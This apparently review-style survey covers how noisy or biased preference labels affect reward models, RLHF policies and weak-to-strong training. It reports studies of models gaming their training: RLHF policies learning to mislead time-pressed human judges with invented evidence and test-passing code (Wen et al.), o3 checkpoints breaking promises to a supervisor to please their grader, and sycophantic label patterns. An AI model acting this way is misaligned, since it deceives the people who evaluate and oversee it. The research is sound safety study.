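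*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter reward model after replacing 25% of its labels with random levels from the seven-level scale the judges had used. Accuracy stayed at about 65% on one benchmark and fell from 84.3% to 80.4% on another. Three of the seven levels point the wrong way, so the corruption reversed only about 11% of all labels and turned another 4% into ties. That leaves 75% of the signal and gives a multiplier of about 1.8.

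Replacing half of the labels, which gives a multiplier of 4, lowered accuracy to 62.9% and 75.7%. Afsharrad and colleagues also moved labels up or down by one level. Accuracy on the second benchmark then varied between 80.8% and 84.6%, with no clear relation to the number of labels moved. A one-level change never reverses a preference, so we can learn little from these results about wrong labels, but they suggest that differences of a few points between runs may be due to chance.

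Aouad and colleagues tested a much higher error rate, using a large reward model in place of human judges. They drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The gain from training still grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels. This curve explained 95.1% of the variation for the smallest reward model and 96.3% for the next size up, compared with about 99% for clean labels. They also proved that their upper limit on the gain applies equally to noisy labels.

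A good fit shows that the curve kept its shape, but it doesn't measure how much of the gain was lost. The shape suggests that the loss was modest. If 33.6% of labels flipped regardless of content, 300,000 of them would be only as informative as about 32,000 clean ones, but √(ln M) would fall by just 9%. A developer with a very large dataset can tolerate many errors because most of the labels were adding little. Bradley-Terry errors also fall mostly on close pairs, where choosing the worse answer does the least harm.

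Wu's results are compatible with this, even though errors on close pairs did the most damage there. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, DeBERTa ranked 40% of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. Swapping the 30% with the largest margins changed the ranking of only 23%. But Wu swapped every label in the chosen group, so the labels on close pairs were consistently wrong, while in Aouad and colleagues' data a label on a close pair was still right more often than wrong.

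### People who do not notice a swapped choice

Wu tested whether judges would catch wrong labels if they had to explain their choices. Each of 50 people recruited online compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset and explained about half of their choices in writing. For four of the pairs, the explanation page showed the answer the person had rejected, under a heading saying they had selected it.

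Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. Psychologists call this failure choice blindness and had already found it in experiments where people chose between photographs of faces. One participant chose an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then saw the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and praised it for being "specific and accurate". About a fifth of the reasons participants gave drew on the substituted answer in this way. Another third fitted the original choice, so some people apparently remembered what they had liked without noticing the swap.

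The experiment shows that a judge's plausible explanation for a label is weak evidence that the label records what the judge chose. It does not measure how often judges make mistakes, since participants had chosen before the swap and saw only one answer afterwards. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. If both sets of labels had independent errors at the same rate, the multiplier would be about 8.

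Language models were not reliably better at detecting false claims about their own choices. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected while their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When Wu removed that reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, one of the nine, accepted 51.7% of the false claims, up from 1.5%.

### Why a policy can suffer when its reward model looks fine

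Gao, Alon and Metzler measured how label errors affect the trained policy. They took labels from an 11-billion-parameter reward model, corrupted them at rates from 5% to 50%, and used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model on summaries and helpful dialogue. Below 30% error, another 10 percentage points of error lowered the policy's win rate by less than 10 points. Their widely quoted result, that 10 more points of error can lower the win rate by 30 points, applies only above 40% error. Even at 45%, the trained policy beat its starting model more than half the time.

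The losses accelerate because, by the formula for the signal, each additional point of label error removes a larger share of the signal that remains. An increase from 10% to 20% error lowers the signal from 80% to 60%, a loss of a quarter, while an increase from 40% to 50% removes all that is left.

However, comparing a trained policy with its starting model can hide much of the damage, because a poorly trained policy may still beat an untrained one. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) compared policies trained on data with some labels flipped against a policy trained on the original labels, using about 20,000 preference comparisons and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. With ordinary DPO, the win rate against the original-label policy fell from 50% to 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%.

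Ranking accuracy can be an even worse guide to a policy's performance when label errors follow a pattern. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) flipped labels according to features such as answer length. On one dataset, flipping 10% of the labels lowered a DPO policy's ranking accuracy from 98.9% to 93.5%, but its win rate against the starting model fell from 87% to 34%. On another dataset, accuracy kept falling as the researchers flipped more labels, but the win rate partly recovered. Because these flips were not random, the figures overstate the harm that independent mistakes would do.

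One reason for the mismatch is that a small drop in accuracy can accompany a large loss in the quality gained by using the reward model. Suppose that true quality and the reward model's score follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The reward model then ranks a share ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π of pairs correctly, and the gain in true quality from keeping the highest-scoring of n answers is proportional to ρ. If label errors lower ρ from 0.6 to 0.4, accuracy falls only from 70% to 63%, but the gain falls by a third.

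The size of the score differences also affects the policy, although accuracy doesn't measure it. The best policy depends on the reward divided by the KL penalty, so halving every score difference has the same effect as doubling the penalty. A developer can compensate by lowering the penalty, but the policy then moves further towards unusual answers, where the reward model's own mistakes and preference for length have more influence.

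Wu observed this gap between apparent and real progress by having reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the chosen answers. With half of the labels swapped, choosing among more answers did not improve these scores, but the corrupted reward model's own scores kept rising. In the clean condition, the original model was in effect scoring its own choices, so the size of the difference between the two conditions is uncertain.

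Such damage can go unnoticed for months. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with GPT-4 judgments. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

### Losses that allow for mistakes

Because surprising labels produce the largest gradients, a single mistake can outweigh many correct labels. If a model gives A a 95% probability, one flipped label (a gradient of 0.95) cancels 19 correct ones (0.05 each). A noise-corrected loss reduces this effect by including the possibility of a flip in the prediction:

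loss = −log[(1 − η)p + η(1 − p)]

Here p is the model's probability that an unflipped label would record this choice, and η is the estimated flip rate. Setting η to 20% reduces the flipped label's gradient from 0.95 to 0.12 and the correct label's from 0.05 to 0.04. One flipped label then cancels about three correct ones, and the model can stay confident about clear pairs even though some of their labels are wrong.

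Xu and colleagues prove that minimising this loss on flipped data gives the same solution as minimising the ordinary loss on clean data. They let η vary from pair to pair, so the method can also handle errors that depend on length or other features. But the guarantee holds only with unlimited data and a correct model of the flips. A finite set of noisy labels still contains less information than a clean set of the same size, so the corrected loss does not remove the need for more labels.

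There is also a limit to how well any method can identify individual mistakes. Luo and colleagues show that, when each label has a 50% chance of being flipped, the probability of misjudging whether a given label was flipped is 1/(1 + exp(|d|)), even for a method that knows the true score difference d. This probability is 27% for a 1-point difference and 5% for a 3-point difference, because a flipped label is harder to distinguish from an honest choice when the scores are close.

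In their language-model experiment, Luo and colleagues compared several corrections, using another reward model as the judge. rDPO corrects for a known overall flip rate. PLC-DPO and their own method, RW-DPO, adjust individual labels according to how strongly the partly trained policy contradicts them. The table gives win rates against ordinary DPO trained on the original labels:

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
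|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| rDPO | Not tested | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The last two methods seem to make flipped labels harmless, but probably not by identifying them. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the others. PLC-DPO did just as well while spreading its corrections evenly over flipped and unflipped labels. Both also beat ordinary DPO when the researchers had flipped no labels. Much of the benefit may therefore come from preventing the policy from fitting any label too closely, or from limiting the effect of errors already in the dataset.

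Gao, Alon and Metzler tested two simpler ways of restraining training: a stronger KL penalty and more dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Neither reduced the harm from noisy labels, but removing pairs with low-confidence labels helped with some kinds of error.

### Does a stronger model tolerate more errors?

If pretraining has already separated good answers from bad ones, a few labels on the wrong side should matter less. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, make this idea precise for a simplified model in which the internal representations of two kinds of example form two clusters. When the clusters are loose or close together, the number of labels needed grows at least in proportion to

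1 / (γ²(1 − 2η)²)

apart from logarithmic factors. Here γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed. The noise multiplier appears again, but a better representation can offset it. Doubling γ reduces the required number of labels by as much as going from a 25% error rate to none. When the clusters are tight and well separated, and there are enough labels, the model makes almost no mistakes until the flip rate gets close to 50%.

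Im and Li tested the prediction on three Llama models trained to distinguish statements that expressed a desire to remove safety precautions from statements that did not. The distance between the average representations of the two kinds of statement was 3.3 in a 3-billion-parameter model, 5.1 in an 8-billion-parameter model and 7.2 in an instruction-trained version of the larger model. Models with larger distances tolerated more flipped labels. This is the most direct support for the idea that stronger models are more robust to label errors, but the task was much simpler than judging which of two long answers is better.

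*MANTRA* (2025), a study of models for programming tasks, reports that smaller models deteriorated badly when only 5% to 10% of the labels were wrong. Larger models usually tolerated the errors better, but Qwen-2.5-Coder was notably sensitive despite its size.

A stronger model may also be better at learning whatever the labels teach, including mistakes. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) put examples with flipped labels in the prompt, such as positive film reviews marked as negative. Small models largely kept using the ordinary meanings of the labels. Large models followed the flipped labels more readily, and their accuracy fell below chance. This shows that a strong model will not necessarily stick to what it learned in pretraining when the labels contradict it. It does not show that large models are worse at averaging out scattered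 mistakes, because labels that are all reversed form a pattern, and learning from a prompt does not change a model's parameters.

### Wrong and random rewards in mathematics

Researchers can also test the effect of label errors in mathematics training by corrupting the reference answers that a program uses to check a model's work. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some correct reference answers with the wrong answer that the model gave most often. This is a demanding test because the model earns rewards for that wrong answer and learns to give it more often. If the replacement were an answer the model never gave, all its attempts would earn the same reward of zero, and the model would learn nothing from them under GRPO, the usual algorithm.

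With up to 30% wrong references, most models did nearly as well as with correct ones. Beyond that, the results depended on the model and the subject. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% on mathematics and science problems, but got worse at 50% on problems about graphs. Llama models also got worse at 50% and learned the wrong references almost as quickly as the right ones, which the researchers take as a sign of memorisation. Familiarity with the subject may therefore matter more than general ability to how much error a model can absorb.

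A model that keeps improving on noisy labels may still perform much worse than one trained on clean labels. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), models trained on correct references did clearly better on three benchmarks than models trained on data with 50% noise. Five newer algorithms did no better than GRPO on the noisy data. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the performance of the model trained on noisy data began to collapse after 400 training steps, while the model trained on correct references kept improving.

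Noise-corrected losses do not transfer easily to this kind of training. A wrong preference label can only point to the other answer, but a mathematics problem has unlimited wrong answers. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that methods based on the probability of confusing one label with another are therefore unsuitable for such problems.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) found that a Qwen mathematics model improved substantially even when they rewarded its attempts at random, while Llama models gained little or nothing. The Qwen model already tended to work through problems in code, and training made it do so more often regardless of which attempts were rewarded. A model can therefore improve under very noisy rewards without learning anything from them, and a high tolerance for errors in one model family may not carry over to another.

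## What happens when the errors all point the same way?

With more labels, random mistakes average out, but the model learns systematic mistakes more precisely. A stronger pretrained model sometimes ignores systematic mistakes and sometimes learns them better. Experiments suggest that this depends largely on how easily the model can predict the mistakes.

### Judges who reward length

Suppose judges compare pairs of summaries in which one is more accurate than the other. In 60% of the pairs they can check the facts, and they always choose the more accurate summary. In the other 40% they cannot, so they choose the longer one. If length has nothing to do with accuracy, half of those choices are wrong, and so are 20% of all the labels. If these mistakes were random, the developer could make up for them with 2.8 times as many labels. But here a reward model can find a rule that fits every label,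 mistakes included:

| Rule | Agrees with the labels | Picks the more accurate summary |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the more accurate summary | 80% | 100% |
| Prefer the longer summary | 70% | 50% |
| Prefer accuracy where judges can check it, and length elsewhere | 100% | 80% |

More labels strengthen the case for the third rule. An ideal learner might weigh two explanations of the labels. Either judges want accuracy and make random mistakes 20% of the time, or they follow the third rule and slip 1% of the time. Encoding a label takes 0.72 bits on average under the first explanation and 0.01 bits under the second. Even if pretraining had made the first explanation a million times more likely, about 28 labels would cancel that advantage, and with more labels the learner would increasingly favour the wrong rule.

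However, a model can learn the third rule only if it can identify which facts the judges are unable to check. A model that can assess accuracy but can't identify those facts is limited to the rules based on length and accuracy, and accuracy fits the labels better. A weaker model that can't assess accuracy would learn to favour length. Greater ability can therefore help a model avoid learning the judges' mistakes up to a point, and beyond that point help it predict them.

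Training a policy makes the problem worse. A reward model that has learned the third rule starts out right on 80% of pairs, but the policy can raise its score by writing long summaries full of claims that nobody can check. If such claims appeared in 90% of pairs, the rule would pick the more accurate summary only 55% of the time.

Real labels contain biases like this one. *A Long Way To Go* (2023) reports that reward models' scores correlate strongly with length and that reinforcement learning consistently makes answers longer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which people approved flawed answers that were verbose, assertive or flattering. Labels can consistently favor flattery even when judges disagree. If each judge prefers answers that support her own opinion, the opinions may cancel out, but all the labels still fit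 the rule "agree with whoever is asking".

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

It is difficult to measure how much human bias a model has learned, because nobody has gold labels for questions that people cannot judge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, got around this by using a small model in place of the human judges. Their experiments had four steps:

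1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on gold labels. This model became the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor labelled a new set of examples, making mistakes typical of a small model.
3. They fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels alone.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on gold labels, to find the best performance they could expect. They called this the ceiling.

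They then calculated the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student it trains is right 70% of the time, and the same student trained on gold labels would be right 80% of the time, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points, or 50%. It would score 0% if it did no better than its supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as it would have with gold labels.

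The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing in pretraining as the smallest. Students beat their supervisors in almost every test, but by very different margins:

| Task | Gap recovered | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | More of the gap recovered |
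| Chess puzzles | Close to 0% with the smallest supervisors, and over 40% in some cases where the two models were close in size | Less of the gap recovered |
| Human preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Little improvement |

If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, recovering 10% of the gap brings the student to only 62%. This is a poor result for the elicitation argument on the task that matters most to it. If the large model already had a good concept of what people prefer, the weak labels mostly failed to bring it out. Burns and colleagues do not know why preferences were so much harder than the language tasks.

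### Why extra weak labels can lower accuracy

A student that fitted an unlimited number of weak labels perfectly would reproduce its supervisor and recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues saw students move in this direction. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on preferences often rose at first, then fell during the first pass through the training set, so labels it had not seen before were making it worse. Stopping at the best point would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on preferences and 15 more on the language tasks, but finding that point requires gold labels.

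Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, although both were trained to imitate the supervisor and the larger ones had more capacity to learn its mistakes. This is the main evidence for the view that strong models learn the true pattern more readily than the errors in their labels.

This result may not carry over to human judges. The students had never trained to predict the output of small models, so those models' mistakes may have been hard for them to learn. But pretraining teaches models to predict what people write, which may make human mistakes much easier for a strong model to learn.

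The researchers varied the kind of mistake in the labels while keeping the number of mistakes the same. In one experiment, they trained simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of science questions. The student hardly improved on its supervisor when it could predict the supervisor's mistakes perfectly, but it became much more accurate than its labels when the same share of them was wrong at random. The researchers also fine-tuned whole models on labels that were wrong for the longest prompts. The students learned this pattern much faster than they learned a weak model's mistakes. When the mistakes were random, the students often kept improving throughout training.

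The most extreme version added a sentence to each prompt that gave the weak supervisor's verdict and asked what the student thought. The labels were the same as before, but now the student could predict them just by copying the verdict. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. Users who mention an opinion while asking a question give a model a similar hint about which answer they would like.

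So far, strong models have favoured the true pattern over the mistakes in the weak labels mainly when the task was familiar from pretraining, the mistakes were hard to predict, and training on those labels was limited.

### Helping the student to disagree

Burns and colleagues also tried to make students more willing to contradict their supervisors. They replaced each weak label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own verdict

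The student's own verdict is its current prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, the student's verdict is 1, and α is 0.75, the value for the largest students. The target is then 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 83%, so training favours the student's verdict over the supervisor's label. α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, which gives the student time to learn the task from the labels.

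The method raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. But it recovered less than 5% on average when the prompt contained the supervisor's verdict. OpenAI's summary of the project, *Weak-to-strong generalization*, also reports that the method does not work on ChatGPT preference data.

A different approach worked better for preferences. Before giving the student weak labels, the researchers trained it to predict the text of the prompts and answers, without telling it which answers people had preferred. This recovered another 10% to 20% of the gap, bringing the total to 30% to 40% when combined with stopping training at the best moment. Some of the answers came from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned from the quality of those answers as well as from seeing more relevant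 text.

Weak labels may also improve a model's internal representations more than its answers. On some of the language tasks, a simple classifier trained on gold labels to read the pretrained model's internal activity was right 72% of the time. The same kind of classifier was right 78% of the time when the model had first been fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for a model fine-tuned entirely on gold labels. The biased labels had made the correct answer easier to read from the model's internal activity, even though its own answers still reflected some of the bias.

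Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, offer a mathematical explanation of how weak labels can bring out existing knowledge. They study small two-layer networks in which each prompt and answer is a point in a space with d dimensions, and the reward for a task depends on a single direction in that space. Pretraining has narrowed the strong model's search for this direction to a smaller region of s dimensions. They prove that the number of weakly labelled examples needed to find it grows in proportion to s^1.5, apart from logarithmic factors, however large d is. A learner without this prior knowledge needs a number that grows at least in proportion to d. If s is 100 and d is 10,000, s^1.5 is 1,000, a tenth of d.

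More labels are guaranteed to improve the student only until it is about as close to the true direction as the weak supervisor is. The proof also requires the supervisor to be nearly right from the start, with an error no larger than roughly 1/√s. It therefore explains how a student can learn from few labels given by a fairly good judge, but it does not cover a judge that strongly favors longer answers.

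### Removing the labels most likely to be wrong

Another option is to discard doubtful labels before training the student. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a weak supervisor's answer was correct, based on the supervisor's internal activity at the end of the answer. The network learned from gold labels on one dataset, then rated the supervisor's answers on another. The student trained only on the answers with the highest ratings.

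This worked very well on general knowledge questions. In one test, a supervisor with 1 billion parameters labelled questions for a student with 13 billion:

| Training of the student | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.8% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% |
| Weak labels with the highest ratings | 80.9% |
| The same number of gold labels | 81.2% |

In five of eight supervisor-student pairings, training on the selected labels was statistically as good as training on gold labels, and in one it was better. With one of the two supervisors, about 98% of the selected labels were correct, so the student had few errors to overcome.

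The method still needs gold labels, but they can come from a related task where they may be plentiful. It became less reliable when the task format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested it only on facts, mathematics and chess, which all have definite answers. Developers also have no equivalent of the supervisor's internal activity when the supervisor is a person, so they would need some other sign that a question is too hard for a human judge.

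### Gold labels with a bias of their own

Even a student that matches its ceiling may have learned preferences that hold only for one group of judges. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained students on weak labels from one preference dataset and tested them on datasets from other projects, which used different prompts and gave judges different instructions. The supervisors had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and the students had 8 billion.

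On new comparisons from the same dataset, students trained on weak labels were on average 1.0 percentage point less accurate than the ceiling. On other datasets the shortfall was 6.4 points, but weak labels caused only about 1.2 points of it. The rest remained when students trained on the original dataset's gold labels, because those labels partly reflected conventions that the other datasets did not share. More gold labels from the same project would presumably have taught the students those conventions more thoroughly.

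The small shortfall on familiar comparisons does not necessarily contradict the 10% recovery that Burns and colleagues found for preferences, because these students were not plain pretrained models. The Llama students, for example, had already been through instruction training, which may have taught them things that the weak labels did not. The gap between supervisor and ceiling was also often tiny, and recovery percentages are erratic when the gap they are divided by is tiny. In one test with Qwen models, the gap was about a quarter of a point, so an improvement of 0.45 points counted as recovering 173% of it. Where the gap was widest, at about 5.3 points, the student recovered 32%.

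Le and colleagues suspected that training on weak labels distorts useful representations from pretraining. They added a penalty that grows with the distance between the student's internal activity and that of an untouched copy of the same model. On average, this reduced the shortfall on other datasets from 6.4 to 5.5 points, and the part caused by weak labels from 1.2 to 0.2. A Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 beat its supervisor on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons by 1.5 points without the penalty and 8.2 with it. A Qwen student in the same test did 2.6 points worse than its supervisor even with the penalty.

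### Biases that come from pretraining

Staying close to the pretrained model, or giving weight to the student's own predictions, helps only where the pretrained model is right, and pretraining can itself cause systematic errors. Methods that use no labels have the same problem, because they can pick up a feature that the model represents more prominently than truth.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares how reward models rank words associated with different human values. Reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured words related to what psychologists call agency (such as competence and ambition), while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words related to communion (such as warmth and cooperation). The same pattern appeared in the instruction-trained and original pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma. The researchers found it both in the probabilities the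 models gave to individual words and when they used the difference between the two models as a reward. A developer's choice of pretrained model can therefore influence which values the reward model favours, before anyone has labelled an answer.

Unlike a bias in the judges, a bias from pretraining can shrink as labels accumulate, but only if the judges do not share it and the labels are relevant to it. As a rough calculation, suppose a pretrained model predicts that people will prefer the warmer of two answers 73% of the time, when they are in fact evenly split. Each label on such a pair supplies about 0.17 bits of evidence against the bias on average, so an ideal learner needs about 58 of them to cancel odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the biased view. If only one pair in 100 is a clean test of warmth, that means about 5,800 labels. A project with a few hundred labels might never correct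 the bias, and its developers would have little reason to notice, because the bias would affect so few of their test pairs.

Needing fewer labels can therefore create a problem that is easy to miss. The less a reward model learns from labels, the more its scores depend on the pretrained model's existing biases.

### Answers that persuade people who are short of time

In the experiments so far, models or existing datasets supplied the labels. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF also makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the arguments and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for each argument or ten minutes for each program, and they earned more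 for correct decisions.

For the story questions, the researchers trained policies against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of arguments about such stories, and the other from people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they gave a reward if the code passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because the students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. In all three cases, people approved the trained model's answers more often, although the answers were hardly any more likely to be correct:

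| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges were no less careful after RLHF. They used the full three minutes for the stories both before and after, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the model had become better at inventing convincing evidence, such as economic statistics, and its arguments no longer contained contradictions. Its programs were harder to read and tended to pass whatever tests the judges wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test a judge tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program failed the judge's first test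 but passed 58.3% of the full set. When the researchers instead trained the model with a reward for correct answers, its mistakes misled people far less often.

The story results are weaker evidence than they appear. For their ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models had never seen the stories. The reward models could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. The policy saw such a short extract from each story that in about 87% of cases it lacked the information to answer the question. It could not learn to answer those questions correctly, so persuasion was one of the few ways left to raise its score.

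Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer Llama model as the policy and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the tests with human judges. The programming task had similar but smaller problems, with about a third of the prompts cut short, though the researchers would be surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

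In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team defended the missing stories as realistic, since people with little time cannot check a long document either. They added that RLHF software commonly cuts prompts short. Both sides may be partly right. The experiment closely imitates a judge who can check nothing, the extreme case of the judges who fall back on length. It is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training, where judges can check many of the facts and a model can often score well by being right.

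### Learning what the grader rewards

A capable model could learn to do whatever its grader (the program or model that scores its answers) rewards, rather than learning a separate rule for each bias. Its scores alone would not show developers whether it shares their aims.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) by changing what models believed about their graders. They used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned one version of each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which described company leaders who value honesty and a grader that rewards completing the task. For a second version, they swapped the two preferences. Both versions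 then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two columns grew from 16 points to 78 during training, and the late model's written reasoning often made the choice explicit. The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They told models that graders preferred one style and that users or company leaders preferred the other. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models chose the graders' preferred style more often as training went on, although the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. When the documents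 gave users and company leaders opposing preferences and didn't mention graders, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please graders, users and company leaders respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. They also tested a version that had learned to cheat on coding tests. Changing this version's beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

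These experiments covered coding tasks, where automatic tests often supply the reward, so they do not show that training on human preference labels has the same effect. The documents also had unintended effects on behaviour. In the early copy of o3, both sets made broken promises much less common, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty. The released version of o3, unlike these copies, went through safety training.

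If models do learn to follow their graders, correcting one bias at a time will not be enough. Developers who discovered that their judges rewarded length could collect better labels, and the model would stop padding its answers. But a model that follows the grader would score just as well on the new labels as one that pursues the developers' aims, so training would not favor those aims.

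## Can a pretrained model learn to judge answers with no labels at all?

Developers could avoid passing on their judges' biases by not using judges. If a model has already learned a concept of a good answer in pretraining, it might be able to label its own training data. On several standard tests, models trained on their own labels did about as well as those trained on a few thousand human or gold labels. They did much worse when something else in the data stood out more than the quality the researchers wanted them to judge. Simple versions of the method also gained little or nothing from larger datasets.

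### Looking for truth inside the model

An early method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), appeared in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It relies on the fact that a statement and its opposite cannot both be true. Researchers take a question such as "Are cats mammals?", answer it once with "Yes" and once with "No", and record the model's internal activity each time. They then train a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity, to give each version a probability of being true. If p₁ is the probability for "Yes" and p₂ the probability for "No", training minimises

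loss = [p₁ − (1 − p₂)]² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The method needs no labels and leaves the model unchanged.

A probe can reach a loss of zero without tracking truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that it can do so by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, suppose a probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 whenever the question contains the letter z, and does the reverse for all other questions. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero even though the probe only detects the letter z.

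The property a probe finds depends on what is most prominent in the model's activity. Farquhar and colleagues randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to prompts that asked whether a film review was positive. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the reviewer's. Two other label-free methods made the same mistakes.

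### Labels that predict each other

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) asks more of the labels than that they avoid contradicting each other. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels from which the pretrained model can predict each label using all the others. No person or other model supplies a label during the search, which makes ICM the strongest test so far of the elicitation argument. The score for a labelled dataset D is

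U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

To calculate the mutual predictability, P(D), the researchers hide each label in turn, show the model all the other labeled examples, and add up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the hidden labels. I(D) counts the contradictions, and α, usually 50, sets the balance between P(D) and I(D).

The paper illustrates the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
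2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Statements 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must 3 and 4. That leaves four of the 16 possible labellings. A model with an ordinary concept of harmlessness should find False, True, False, True the most predictable, because someone who thinks honesty is more harmless than lying will probably also object to cheating on tests. The paper gives no probabilities, but invented ones show how the score works:

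| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 90% | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| True, False, True, False | 70% | −1.43 | 0 | −71 |
| False, True, True, False | 30% | −4.82 | 0 | −241 |
| True, True, True, True | 95% | −0.21 | 4 | −14 |

(The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.) With these figures, the best score goes to calling everything true. A model that has seen three True labels in a row will readily predict a fourth, and contradictions cost little when α is 50. Wen and colleagues ran into this problem too, and found many contradictions in the labels when they relied on the score alone. Their search therefore repairs contradictions directly:

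1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, or return to one that already has a label, and give it the label the model finds most probable in view of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try every consistent combination for the two examples and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Accept the change if U has risen. If U has fallen by an amount Δ, accept the change with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T starts at 10 and declines.
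5. Repeat until the dataset has labels.

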